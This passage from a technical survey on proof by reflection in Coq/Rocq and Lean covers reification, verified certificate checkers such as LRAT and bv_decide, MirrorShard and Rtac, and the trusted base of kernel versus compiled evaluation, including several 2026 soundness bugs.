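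Other cases are harder to find. The post describes an attempt to run parts of CompCert inside Coq, where many of CompCert's functions return an answer together with a proof that it is right. An opaque proof usually does not matter there, because the answer does not depend on it. But Coq's `decide equality` tactic, which writes comparison functions automatically, had produced one for lists that inspected the proof that the first elements were equal before comparing the rest. Comparing two one-element lists returned a 40-line term. Making the opaque proof transparent only led to a 200-line term, stuck on a lemma in the standard library. The post's author spent hours on such repairs before tracing the problem to the tactic, and then wrote a replacement that does not inspect the proofs.

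Types that contain numbers cause similar trouble. Suppose a function that adds one element to the end of a list produces a list of length n + 1 where its type requires 1 + n, and the programmer uses a library lemma to convert one into the other. Evaluation stops at the lemma because it is opaque. *Computing with opaque proofs*, a post by the Systems and Formalisms Lab, gives an example in which Coq therefore cannot prove by evaluation that doubling the elements of 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 2, 4, 6, 8. Making the lemma transparent helps, but every lemma it depends on may need the same change. The post's neater solution is to ignore the lemma's proof and call a function that compares the two numbers again. The function returns a new, transparent proof that they are equal, so evaluation can continue.

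### Large terms and slow reification

Evaluation can also take too long even when nothing blocks it. Gross and colleagues tested an expression with 25 nested definitions, in which x₀ is 10 · 10 and each later variable is the square of the one before. If the system replaces every variable by its definition, x₂₄ contains 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, copies of x₀. Their simple evenness checker took 19 seconds on it. Giving the data type an expression for local definitions solves this, because the checker can then process each definition once. But this addition made every reification method they surveyed much more complicated or slower, and usually both.

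Reification is often the slowest part of a proof by computation. Gross and colleagues found that with the popular methods it could take up most of a proof's time, unless someone wrote a plugin in OCaml, the language Coq is written in. They implemented reification in 18 ways and added a new one that barely inspects the goal. For example, 2 · 2 in unary is `mul (S (S O)) (S (S O))`. Their tactic replaces the symbols `mul`, `S` and `O` with variables, which gives a function of three arguments. This function returns 2 · 2 when applied to the original symbols, and the reified expression when applied to the constructors of the data type. The method takes two to four lines of tactic code and was faster than 16 of the 18 others in every test. Only the OCaml plugin was consistently faster.

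Even when reification is fast, the kernel still has to perform the safety check, in which it compares the meaning of the data with the original goal. In the tests with local definitions, this comparison often took longer than the reification. The time it takes can also depend on which definition the kernel unfolds first, and Gross and colleagues had to tell Coq to unfold the meaning function first.

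### Why Lean has used it less

Rocq's kernel suits this kind of proof because it evaluates quickly. In *A compiled implementation of strong reduction*, Grégoire and Leroy (2002) gave Coq, as Rocq was then called, an evaluator that first compiles terms to bytecode and was much faster than its existing interpreter. Lean's developers kept their kernel's evaluator simple. In *cool paper on reification*, Ashworth (2018) asked on Lean's forum whether Lean had an equivalent of Coq's compiled evaluator. Mario Carneiro answered that it did not, and that reflection through the kernel was possible but "not very fast". Baek's tactic for Cooper's algorithm, which was fully proved but slow, used this kind of reflection. Lean's tactics ran outside the kernel on a faster virtual machine, so it made sense to do the calculation in the tactic and give the kernel a finished proof to check.

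The tactics in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, still mostly do this. *A Lean Tactic for Normalizing Expressions in an Algebra over a Ring* (Mellendijk, 2026) describes how Mathlib's `ring` tactic builds a large proof term for the kernel. There is little pressure to replace it with a reflective version, because the expressions in Mathlib tend to be small and `ring` accounts for only about 36 seconds of work when the whole library is compiled.

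Lean's kernel also has a problem with definitions that will not reduce. It evaluates recursive functions using recursors, the basic recursion schemes that come with each inductive type. In Amin's discussion, Jireh Loreaux pointed out that this fails for functions defined by well-founded recursion, where a separate proof shows that the recursion ends. Programmers often need such functions, for example to merge two sorted lists when either list may shrink at a given step.

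Lean's developers have nevertheless built a reflective solver for ring equations into `grind`, a general automation tactic, though they had to adapt much of its code, in *Init.Grind.Ring.CommSolver*, to the kernel. Many of the polynomial functions have two versions, an ordinary one and one that uses recursors directly so that the kernel can evaluate it, with a theorem that the two agree. The kernel version of the merging function, for instance, uses one recursor inside another. Rings in which some multiple of 1 is zero have separate copies of the functions, because a single general version would have required extra steps in the kernel. None of these functions can stop partway through a long calculation, so Lean has another set of polynomial functions, with guards, for use outside proofs.

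The effort seems to have made proofs faster. In Amin's discussion, Junyan Xu reported that `decide` took 3 seconds to prove (1 + X)¹¹ = 1 + X¹¹ for polynomials with coefficients modulo 11 by evaluating both sides. Miller then proved it with `grind` in 28 milliseconds, and found that the generated proof was reflective. They may have used different computers, but a hundredfold difference probably comes mostly from how the two programs represent polynomials and calculate with them. Mathlib's `ring` supports exponents that contain variables, so it still handles some equations that the solver in `grind` does not.

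## Certificate checkers and certified tactic frameworks

The evenness checker and `ring` each handle one kind of goal, and every other kind needs its own procedure and soundness proof. Developers have tried to get more use out of each proof in two ways. One is to verify a checker for a standard certificate format, so that it can accept proofs from any solver that produces that format. The other is to verify the parts of a tactic language, so that users can combine them into new procedures without proving each one sound from scratch.

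### Checking a refutation

Much of the work on certificates concerns the satisfiability problem, SAT. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each of which joins literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that there are none, it has to supply a certificate, and a common format for this is LRAT. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, uses this small example:

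1: x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃  
2: x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃  
3: x₁ ∨ ¬x₂  
4: ¬x₁ ∨ x₂  
5: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃  
6: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃

The certificate adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Its first line is `7 1 2 0 1 2 0`. This adds clause number 7, made up of literals 1 and 2, so x₁ ∨ x₂. After the first zero come the hints, which are the numbers of the clauses that justify the new one, here also 1 and 2. To check the line, suppose clause 7 is false, so that x₁ and x₂ are both false. Then clause 1 can hold only if x₃ is true, and clause 2 only if x₃ is false. So clause 7 must hold whenever the first six do. The other additions work the same way:

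| New clause | Hints | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 8: x₁ | 7, 3 | If x₁ is false, clause 7 makes x₂ true, and clause 3 fails |
| 9: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 5, 6 | If x₁ and x₂ are true, clause 5 makes x₃ true, and clause 6 fails |
| 10: ¬x₁ | 9, 4 | If x₁ is true, clause 9 makes x₂ false, and clause 4 fails |
| 11: empty | 8, 10 | Clause 8 makes x₁ true, and clause 10 fails |

Without the hints, the checker would have to search for the right clauses. Other lines of the certificate delete clauses that the solver no longer needs, which saves memory. LRAT also allows adding clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as they cannot remove the last solution. Solvers use such clauses, for example, to skip solutions that are mirror images of others.

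Lean comes with an LRAT checker called `verifyCert`. Its soundness theorem has the same form as the one for the evenness checker, with the certificate as an extra input:

for every formula F and certificate c, if `verifyCert F c` = true, then no assignment satisfies F

The proof considers each kind of line in turn. An ordinary addition leaves the set of solutions unchanged, the second kind leaves at least one solution if there was one, and a deletion only removes a constraint. So if F had a solution, every later list of clauses would have one too, and none could contain the empty clause. The theorem holds for every c, so nobody has to trust the solver that wrote the certificate or the program that delivered it. Szeider tested this by damaging the data for two small problems in 13 ways, such as swapping parts of a certificate or cutting it short, and Lean rejected all 13.

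### SMTCoq, the earlier model

In *A Matter of Trust*, Keller (2013) calls verifying a tool itself the autarkic approach and checking a certificate for each of its answers the skeptical approach. Even a small change to a verified tool requires changing its proof, whereas a certificate checker still works when the tool changes, as long as the certificate format stays the same.

Keller's SMTCoq, developed with Michaël Armand, Benjamin Grégoire and Laurent Théry, took the skeptical approach in Coq. It accepts certificates from SAT solvers and from SMT solvers, which also handle theories such as linear arithmetic, so that x < y can serve as a literal. SMTCoq has three parts. The first represents the solver's formulas as data and gives their meaning in Coq. The second is a checker proved correct in Coq, containing smaller checkers for logical steps and for individual theories. The third is an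 unverified OCaml preprocessor that converts the output of different solvers into one certificate format. If a solver's output changes, the preprocessor has to be adjusted, but the Coq proofs stay the same.

### bv_decide

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic follows a similar plan for bitvectors, which are numbers with a fixed number of bits, like those in a processor. Suppose a user wants to prove that (x AND y) + (x OR y) = x + y for all 8-bit numbers x and y, where AND and OR work on each bit separately. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic starts a proof by contradiction by assuming that the two sides differ. It simplifies this assumption with known lemmas and reifies the result. A verified function then "bit-blasts" the reified data, turning each 8-bit number into eight Boolean variables and each operation into a circuit of AND gates and inverters. The tactic converts the circuit into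 clauses and calls CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that ships with Lean. If CaDiCaL finds a solution, the goal is false and the user gets a counterexample. Otherwise, CaDiCaL returns an LRAT certificate, `verifyCert` checks it, and the tactic combines the theorems for the separate stages into a proof of the goal.

The translation is verified, and only the search happens outside the logic. Lean runs the final check as compiled code and records the result as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Users can save the certificate to a file, and another tactic, `bv_check`, will then prove the same theorem on a machine without a SAT solver.

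A developer can add an operation to `bv_decide` with one simplification lemma if existing operations can express it. Otherwise, the developer has to add a constructor to the data type, write a circuit for the operation and prove the circuit correct.

*Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting* (Böving, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tests the tactic on all the bitvector problems in SMT-LIB, a standard benchmark library. The tactic solved more of them than CoqQFBV, previously the best verified bit-blaster. It also verified over 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM, one of the compilers in which random testing had found many bugs.

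### Certificates too large to store

The checker in `bv_decide` also works for problems that have nothing to do with bitvectors. Szeider's tool lrat-catcher feeds it certificates piece by piece, while the solver is still writing them, and turns the outcome into a Lean theorem. The older `lrat_proof` command in Mathlib builds a proof term with a step for every line, and it ran out of memory on a certificate of 63 MB. Szeider compared several checkers on one of 276 MB, which concerns a bound on a Ramsey number:

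| Checker | Processor time | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-catcher, reading a stream | 13.1 s | 1.58 GB | Lean theorem |
| The same checker, whole file at once | 24.6 s | 4.41 GB | Lean theorem |
| cake_lpr, verified in HOL4 | 8.26 s | 8.93 GB | Verdict |
| lrat_isa, verified in Isabelle | 0.72 s | 0.03 GB | Verdict |

The fastest checker read a compact binary version of the file, and lrat-catcher took 10.8 seconds on the same format, 15 times as long. Later proofs cannot cite a standalone checker's verdict as a lemma, though. This matters for very large problems, which people split into cases. If each case is a theorem, a single lemma can combine them with a proof that the cases cover every possibility. Szeider proved in this way that 312 is the smallest n such that any colouring of the numbers 1 to n in red and blue contains 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue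 ones. The certificates for the 909,558 cases totalled 25.9 TB, but none had to stay on disk. The solver used 4,045 hours of processor time and Lean used 1,087.

Such a composition can easily go wrong, as it did in a still larger run. Szeider checked 174 TB of certificates for the empty hexagon problem, a question about points in the plane, and every certificate passed. But the version of the tool used for this run described all the incoming streams by the same constant, so the axioms recording the separate checks could not all be true together. Szeider does not claim the combined theorem. The current version gives each import its own constant.

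### Joining SAT to algebra

Some proofs need two kinds of certificate. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, November 2026) treats circuits that multiply two numbers. One can verify such a circuit with algebra. If we treat 0 and 1 as numbers, an AND gate with inputs a and b outputs ab, and an inverter turns x into 1 − x. The circuit is correct if the equation "output = product of the inputs" follows from the equations for its gates. An algebraic certificate lists the steps of this derivation. Each step writes a polynomial as a sum of multiples of earlier ones, and the checker only has to recompute the sum.

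Many multipliers end with a fast adder, and for some kinds of adder the polynomials become far too large during verification. Two tools use SAT solvers to avoid this. AMulet2 replaces the adder with a simple one that works digit by digit, and uses a SAT solver to show that the new circuit is equivalent to the old one. TalisMan2 guesses linear relations between the gates and uses a SAT solver to prove each guess. One such relation is 2c + u = x + y + z, which holds for a circuit that adds three bits x, y and z to produce a sum bit u and a carry c.

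Checkers for both kinds of certificate already existed, but when run separately, both would accept even if the algebraic certificate described a different circuit from the one in the file, or the SAT formula compared the wrong pair of circuits. Kaufmann and Saccomani prevented this by having Lean read the circuit from its file and compute the gate equations and the SAT formula itself. They had to prove only one direction of the SAT encoding, that any input on which the claim fails would give a solution of the formula. If `verifyCert` then confirms that the formula has no solutions, the claim holds for every input. The result is a single theorem stating that the circuit in the file multiplies. Readers still have to trust the code that parses the file and the record of which inputs belong to which number, because these determine what the theorem is about.

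They tested 192 multiplier designs for 64-bit numbers, and both methods certified all of them.

| | AMulet2 | TalisMan2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT refutations per circuit | At most 1 | 62 to 16,997 |
| Typical checking time in Lean | 16 to 34 s for 154 of the designs | 33 s (median) |
| Longest checking time in Lean | 396 s | 359 s |

Reflection made these times possible. Kaufmann and Saccomani first turned every algebraic step into a Lean theorem and proved it with a ring tactic, but even a 607-step certificate for an 8-bit multiplier took 80 seconds. They then wrote an algebraic checker as a function, proved it sound, and ran it as compiled code. Lean's kernel could not have run the checker, because evaluating the check there for a 2-bit multiplier took more than 40 GB of memory.

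### MirrorShard and its verified hints

A certificate checker suits problems that an existing solver can handle. But people who verify programs often define new predicates, such as "the memory at address p contains a search tree for the set s", that no solver supports. With ordinary tactics, the user can add lemmas about the predicate as hints, and the kernel checks the proof that the tactic builds from them. A reflective prover skips that check, so its hints must be proved correct before it uses them.

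MirrorShard, built by Malecha and colleagues for Coq, was in their view the first reflective prover with reusable hints. It works with separation logic, in which one can say that two descriptions apply to separate parts of memory. The user can extend it in three ways:

- Refinement hints are theorems that allow one description of memory to replace another. For instance, if p is not 0, then a linked list at p consists of a cell at p and a shorter list at the address stored in that cell. Once the user has proved such a theorem, a tactic converts it into data for the prover.
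- Base theory provers are functions that settle side conditions such as "p is not 0". Malecha and colleagues wrote four, including one for 32-bit arithmetic and one for array bounds.
- Memory evaluators are functions that work out what a read or write does to a given structure, such as an array.

The last two need a soundness proof for the function, which is much more work than proving a lemma. The user then bundles hints and proofs into a package. MirrorShard's soundness theorem covers any package, so the user can add a new data structure without proving the prover correct again.

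Dependent types made it awkward to combine packages. MirrorShard's data refer to types by their position in a list. An arithmetic prover may need machine words at position 0, and a prover about lists may need lists at position 1. Assuming a proof that position 0 contains words is not enough, because the types are then only provably equal, as with the lists of lengths n + m and m + n, and Coq rejects even the statement that a value from position 0 is a multiple of 4. Malecha and colleagues instead wrote a function that takes any list of types and puts words at position 0. The type at that position now evaluates to words, so the kernel accepts the statement, and compatible packages can be combined without further proof.

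In a test with linked lists, the older proof-generating tactics timed out on a list of 32 cells, while MirrorShard finished in under a second. MirrorShard was not clearly faster on complete programs, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because it also had to prove that programs never access invalid memory. About two thirds of the time was still spent in ordinary tactics, which reflection had not replaced.

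### MirrorCore and Rtac

MirrorShard's users could add hints but could not change the proof strategy. Malecha (2015), in *Extensible Proof Engineering in Intensional Type Theory*, let users write the strategy too. His MirrorCore library provides a general data type for terms, to which users add their own basic types and symbols. It also includes a function that gives terms their meaning and a verified algorithm for unification, which fills in unknowns so that two terms match. On top of MirrorCore he built Rtac, a language modelled on Ltac, Coq's usual tactic language.

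Unlike an Ltac tactic, an Rtac tactic is a function inside the logic. It takes a goal and a context, which lists the variables, assumptions and unknowns in play, and either fails or returns a set of remaining goals and an updated context. A tactic is sound if, whenever it succeeds,

the remaining goals, in the new context, imply the original goal

and the new context is a legitimate extension of the old one, for example with an unknown filled in. A tactic that fails has proved nothing, so failure is always allowed.

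The condition on contexts is needed because goals can share unknowns. Suppose two goals are n = 0 and n = 1, where n is unknown. Each has a solution on its own, but no n solves both. Rtac therefore requires a proof that works for every value of n still allowed. A tactic may solve the first goal by setting n to 0, but this choice goes into the context, and the second goal becomes 0 = 1.

Users build larger tactics with combinators. `ALT t₁ t₂` runs t₁ and, if that fails, runs t₂. Its soundness theorem is

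`rtac_sound t₁` → `rtac_sound t₂` → `rtac_sound (ALT t₁ t₂)`

`ALT` is sound because any result comes from t₁ or t₂, and both are sound by assumption. Another combinator runs t₂ on every goal that t₁ leaves, and it is sound because the two implications chain. A third allows recursion, but only to a fixed depth because functions in Coq's logic must terminate. The basic tactic `APPLY`, which applies a lemma, is sound if the lemma is true.

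To prove numbers even, a user can therefore prove three lemmas: 0 is even, n + 1 is even if n is odd, and n + 1 is odd if n is even. The tactic tries these repeatedly, and Coq can build its soundness proof automatically by following the tactic's structure. Malecha also wrote a version of Coq's search tactic `eauto` that takes a list of lemmas as an argument. Its soundness proof needed some manual work because the list is arbitrary, but users can change the search itself, for instance to try all short proofs before longer ones, which is hard in Ltac.

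### How Rtac compares with Ltac

Malecha timed evenness proofs for numbers up to 1,024, and a custom reflective function again easily beat a step-by-step Ltac tactic. A direct translation of that tactic into Rtac was hardly faster than the Ltac version. In MirrorCore's syntax, 1,024 takes more than 2,048 constructors, and the tactic keeps computing on this large term. The Rtac version became much faster when he treated the whole number as a single symbol. He also had to remove unknowns from the goals as soon as they had values, because otherwise the time grew with the square of the number.

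The custom function is less flexible, however. It cannot prove that x + 2 is even when x is, because its evaluation gets stuck on the variable. To prove that 2²⁰ is even, it must first write the number out in unary, which crashed Coq. With Rtac, a one-line change lets the tactic use the lemma that positive powers of even numbers are even.

Rtac did better on larger tasks. When proving that two sums with the same terms in a different order are equal, it became faster than Ltac at about eight terms, although both ran the same search. Its developers also rewrote a verifier for very simple programs, which add one to each of several variables, in little more than a day. This cut the verification time from 151 seconds to less than 2. Rtac was 42 times faster than Ltac, and 13 times faster than a newer rewriting tactic in Coq, at moving ten existential quantifiers to the front of a formula with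 16 parts.

### What the frameworks cost

The encoding causes much of the trouble. In MirrorShard's first version, reification in Ltac took almost half the verification time, because Coq type-checks every intermediate term again as Ltac builds it. Malecha and colleagues rewrote this part in OCaml, which cut the time for ten examples from about 32 minutes to 22 seconds. Evaluation was also difficult, because Coq had to compute the prover's answer without unfolding the user's own definitions. One method required a list of the roughly 450 names that Coq was allowed to unfold, and a single missing name could produce terms that filled 8 GB of memory in under a minute.

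MirrorShard numbers the bound variables in quantified formulas by position, and these numbers are easy to get wrong. Malecha and colleagues kept finding numbering bugs, including some that their tests had missed, until they finished the soundness proofs. The proofs were useful for debugging but took a lot of work.

Precise types slowed evaluation. A function that compares two values can return a boolean, or it can return a proof that the values are equal or different. Returning a proof is neater, but Coq then has to evaluate the proofs as well, and switching to booleans cut the time by 40%. MirrorCore avoids some difficulties by supporting only simple types, but lemmas that apply to every type, or that involve types containing numbers, then need workarounds.

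Code inside the logic cannot call Ltac, so users who moved to Rtac lost Coq's existing tactics, including the one for linear arithmetic. They had to write and verify replacements.

### Which of these people use now

Certificate checking is in active use. Lean includes `bv_decide` and its checker, and other tools build on them. Besides Szeider's work and the multiplier proofs, *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) presents BitModEq, which rewrites statements about finite fields as statements about bitvectors and passes these to `bv_decide`. MirrorShard and Rtac, by contrast, seem to have remained research tools. Their best-known applications, such as the verification of a small web server with MirrorShard, date from the 2010s.

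The difference probably has more to do with who does the work than with speed. SAT solvers keep improving, and an LRAT checker benefits without any change to its soundness proof. Users of `bv_decide` never see a soundness theorem. Users of the frameworks had to describe their domain in a new syntax and maintain proofs about their automation.

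## The evaluators that run verified procedures

A soundness theorem for a checker is useful only once something has established that `check g` = true. The kernel did this for the evenness checker, but it ran out of memory on the multiplier circuits, so Kaufmann and Saccomani used compiled code. Users have to trust whatever program evaluates the checker, because a wrong answer can produce a false theorem even if the checker is correct.

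Compilers sometimes produce wrong code. *Towards Faster Interactive Theorem Provers* (Myreen, 2019) reproduces a small C function that returns whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu 8.04.1 compiled it into code that returned true. A verified checker also returns true or false, so a similar compiler bug could make it accept anything.

The table lists the main evaluators, starting with those that add least to the trusted base. The order is clear at the top and more debatable towards the bottom.

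| Evaluator | Added to the trusted base | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| HOL4 `EVAL`, Isabelle `code_simp` | Nothing | No oracle |
| Rocq's ordinary reduction, Lean `decide` and `decide +kernel` | Nothing, since the kernel already contains the evaluator | No extra axiom |
| Rocq `vm_compute` | A bytecode compiler and a virtual machine | The symbol `<:` in the proof term |
| Isabelle `normalization` | A translator from logical terms to ML and back | An oracle |
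| Rocq `native_compute` | A translator to OCaml and the compilation of its output | The symbol `<<:` in the proof term |
| Isabelle `eval` | The code generator and its settings | An oracle |
| Lean `native_decide` | Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler, an arithmetic library, and hand-written replacements for library functions | An axiom for each evaluation |

### Evaluation by inference

HOL4's `EVAL` takes an expression such as 2 + 2 and returns the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. It unfolds definitions and replaces equals by equals, and each replacement goes through the kernel's rules, so `EVAL` adds no oracle to the theorem's record. Isabelle's `code_simp` works in much the same way, rewriting with the equations that Isabelle's code generator would otherwise turn into ML.

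These methods are slow, which is why Chaieb and Nipkow did not run their verified arithmetic procedures by rewriting. (Candle, a verified relative of HOL Light, has a faster compute rule with its own correctness proof.)

### Evaluation in the kernel

Rocq's ordinary check for definitional equality is lazy, meaning that it computes only as much as the comparison needs. In *Rocq’s Conversion and Reduction Engines*, Melquiond (2026) gives the example of comparing fact(15) with 15 · fact(14), where fact is the factorial function. Written in unary, either number would take more than a trillion successor symbols. Rocq avoids writing them out by comparing the two expressions part by part. If they do not match, it chooses a definition to unfold and compares again. Unfolding fact(15) once gives 15 · fact(14), so the two expressions match.

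Unfolding definitions in a bad order can make a computation much slower. The Rocq Prover manual gives the example of id(fact(n)) = fact(n), where id returns its argument unchanged and Rocq has been told to unfold id late. Rocq then computes the factorials in unary, which takes 0.09 seconds for n = 8 and 0.7 seconds for n = 9. If the user tells Rocq to unfold id first, even n = 100 takes a millisecond. But this instruction applies only while the tactic runs. When Rocq checks the finished proof, it returns to the slow order and times out, unless the user has had that part checked separately beforehand.

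Lean's `decide` normally evaluates a statement twice, first in the elaborator, to check whether it is true, and then in the kernel. With `decide +kernel`, only the kernel evaluates the statement, and it can unfold definitions that the elaborator would not. Neither version adds an axiom, so `#print axioms` does not show that a computation took place.

### Built-in numbers

Lean's kernel stores a million as a binary number, not as a million successor symbols. To add, multiply or compare such numbers, it calls a big-integer library instead of unfolding the recursive definitions. The definitions still determine what the operations mean, and users trust that the library's answers agree with them. The library's speed makes many reflective proofs feasible, and it means that `decide` relies on the library's code. `#print axioms` does not show this reliance.

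Rocq has gone further by adding several built-in types. Melquiond lists 63-bit integers, floating-point numbers, strings, and arrays that keep their earlier versions available. A library represents larger integers as balanced trees with 63-bit integers at the leaves. Readers can see some of these additions. For example, the command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms that describe what each floating-point operation returns. According to the Rocq manual, the fast evaluators perform these operations on the processor's floating-point hardware, which is assumed to follow the IEEE 754 standard.

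### The four colour theorem and bytecode

Ordinary reduction was not enough for the proof of the four colour theorem that Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed in Coq in 2005. The proof uses 633 configurations, none of which can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. To rule one out, a program works through colourings of the ring of countries around it. Roughly speaking, the program shows that each relevant colouring either extends to the countries inside or can be changed into one that does by swapping two colours along a chain. Gonthier and Werner wrote this program inside Coq's logic, proved it correct, and had Coq run it. They needed the compiled evaluator that Grégoire and Leroy had described in 2002 because there were millions of colourings to examine.

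That evaluator, which users call through `vm_compute`, translates Coq terms into bytecode for a modified version of OCaml's virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine cannot compare two functions, because it evaluates a function's body only when the function receives an argument. Suppose the kernel has to compare the function that returns 0 + x with the function that returns x. (Addition recurses on its first argument, so 0 + x evaluates to x.) In the solution Melquiond describes, the evaluator applies each function to a fresh symbol that stands for an unknown value, runs the body, and reads the result back as a term. The machine therefore needs a special case for programs that branch on the form of an unknown value. It leaves the branch unevaluated and continues.

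Grégoire and Leroy proved the design of this machine correct, but not the code that implements it. *Type classes for efficient exact real arithmetic in Coq* (2011) points out that users of `vm_compute` therefore have to trust a bigger kernel. The tactic leaves a type annotation, written `<:`, in the proof term to select the kernel's evaluator. Readers can find the annotation by printing the term, but `Print Assumptions` does not report it because it is not an axiom.

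The bytecode evaluator fully evaluates both sides before comparing them, so it would never finish comparing fact(15) with 15 · fact(14). It also has trouble with large results. *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022) reports a test in which `vm_compute` was fast but ran out of stack space once the product of the test's two size parameters passed about 25,000. The evaluator works best when a long computation has a small result, such as true.

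### Compiled code

Rocq's `native_compute` translates terms into OCaml and compiles them to machine code. It typically runs two to five times as fast as `vm_compute`, but compiling takes time. The Rocq manual recommends it only when `vm_compute` would need at least 5 to 10 seconds and both the input and the output are small.

Isabelle offers two methods that run ML code. `normalization` can evaluate expressions that contain unknowns, using the same idea of applying functions to fresh symbols. `eval` is faster but works only on expressions without unknowns. It also depends on settings that let users map logical types and functions to ML ones, and a wrong mapping can change the answer. Both methods work as oracles, and the command `thm_oracles` shows whether a theorem depends on them.

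In Lean, `native_decide` compiles the check and runs it. The trusted base then includes the code listed in the table, of which the hand-written replacements deserve the most attention. A library author can attach a replacement implementation to a function to make programs faster. Compiled code uses the replacement, but the kernel uses only the original definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that `native_decide` can produce invalid proofs when a replacement disagrees with the original definition.

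Lean 4.29 changed how `native_decide` records its reliance on compiled code. Through version 4.28, the kernel called the compiled code itself, and `#print axioms` showed the general axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. External checkers could not check such proofs because they had no access to Lean's compiler. Breitner announced the new design in *Heads up* (February 2026). The tactic now runs the code before involving the kernel and, if the result is true, adds an axiom stating that this particular check returns true. The axiom's name contains the names of the theorem and the tactic. A reader can therefore see how many compiled evaluations a theorem depends on and what result each one is assumed to have. A kernel that rechecks the proof accepts these axioms without repeating the evaluations.

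### How much time compilation saves

*Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same files. One of its theorems concerns a football pool with eight matches, each ending in a win, a loss or a draw. It states that 486 forecasts are enough to guarantee that at least one gets no more than one match wrong. The checker has to confirm this for all 6,561 possible outcomes. Kaufmann and Saccomani made a similar comparison for their algebraic certificates.

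| Task in Lean | Kernel | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Small covering codes | 99.5 min, 58.7 GiB | 24.0 s, 3.76 GiB |
| Lower bounds for small codes | 103.1 s, 7.46 GiB | 57.1 s, 3.63 GiB |
| Three published football pool codes | 77.1 min, 357 GiB | 37.7 s, 3.75 GiB |
| Certificate for a 1-bit multiplier | 6.1 s | At most 0.2 s |
| Certificate for an 8-bit multiplier | Over 40 GB, unfinished | At most 0.2 s |

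The times for the codes cover whole files, including proofs that involve no heavy computation, which probably explains the small gain in the second row. The kernel runs for the codes also used plain `decide`, so the elaborator's extra evaluation may account for some of their time.

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) provides a much larger example. It proves that multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are integers modulo 2 requires at least 23 multiplications. Tomar produced two versions of the proof in Lean. One runs the largest checks as compiled code, 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel could, and its final theorem depends on 4,381,047 extra axioms. The other runs every check in the kernel and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

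Although the kernel evaluates more slowly than compiled code, the kernel version took about 530,000 processor hours, compared with about 478,000 for the compiled version, because it used better mathematics to avoid some of the work. Tomar replaced a search through 740 billion cases with a short lemma and two searches that together were a tenth of the size. So a check that looks too large for the kernel may become possible if someone reorganises the proof.

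### What went wrong in 2026

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on Lean's discussion forum in January 2026, contains a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof uses a metaprogram to give the kernel a definition containing a malformed number literal, an object in memory that is not a properly constructed natural number. The kernel's built-in arithmetic then returns true for two contradictory comparisons. Lean's kernel relies on everything it receives having been built in the normal way but does not check this, so it did not reject the malformed literal.

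This error affected ordinary kernel evaluation, so avoiding `native_decide` would not have helped. `#print axioms` listed only one standard axiom. `lean4checker`, which rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, accepted the proof because it loaded the same malformed object. SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement, also accepted it, though its maintainer released a fix within hours. Comparator, a similar tool from Lean's developers, rejected the proof because it writes the proof out as text and reads it back in. This turned the malformed literal into an ordinary number, which removed the contradiction.

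Hanson was unsure whether to call this a soundness bug, since the metaprogram had deliberately tampered with the system. Henrik Böving, who designed Comparator, argued that the problem was not specific to numbers, since attackers could probably do similar things with other malformed objects in Lean's compiled files. He considered it unrealistic to make the everyday kernel check for all such objects, and recommended a separate checker for proofs from people who might cheat.

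The next error was in the part of Lean's runtime that manages memory. In April 2026, the kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent fuzzed the library, running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it had found a buffer overflow in the runtime. When a program requests a byte array, the runtime adds the size of a small header to the requested size. It did not check whether the sum fit in 64 bits. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped round to a small number, and the program could then write far beyond the memory it had received.

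Fuzzing caught this error, which no proof checker could have caught because the runtime is C++ code outside the logic. The post does not describe a false theorem, but both Lean and `native_decide` run on this runtime, so an error in it can in principle corrupt a proof check. An external checker with a different runtime avoids the problem, except in compiled evaluations.

The error published in September 2026 did lead to a false theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was not. No one had proved, or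 at least thoroughly tested, that the compiled function agreed with its definition.

The kernel was working correctly here. `#print axioms` revealed the problem by listing an axiom from `native_decide`, but Lean's editor still showed the usual blue check marks. The error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself five days after it.

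Tomar found another way for compiled code and definitions to differ. Lean looks up compiled functions by name and does not check that a library of compiled code was built from the current definitions. Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of False by using a small test checker with an outdated library. For the real proof, each batch of checks therefore records cryptographic hashes of the compiled code it used, and a script rejects any batch whose hashes do not match the final build. Tomar also repeated 382 batches with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the compiled library, and got identical results. These runs tested the library and the C compiler, but they still depended on Lean's own compiler, which produces the code the interpreter runs.

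### When to accept compiled evaluation

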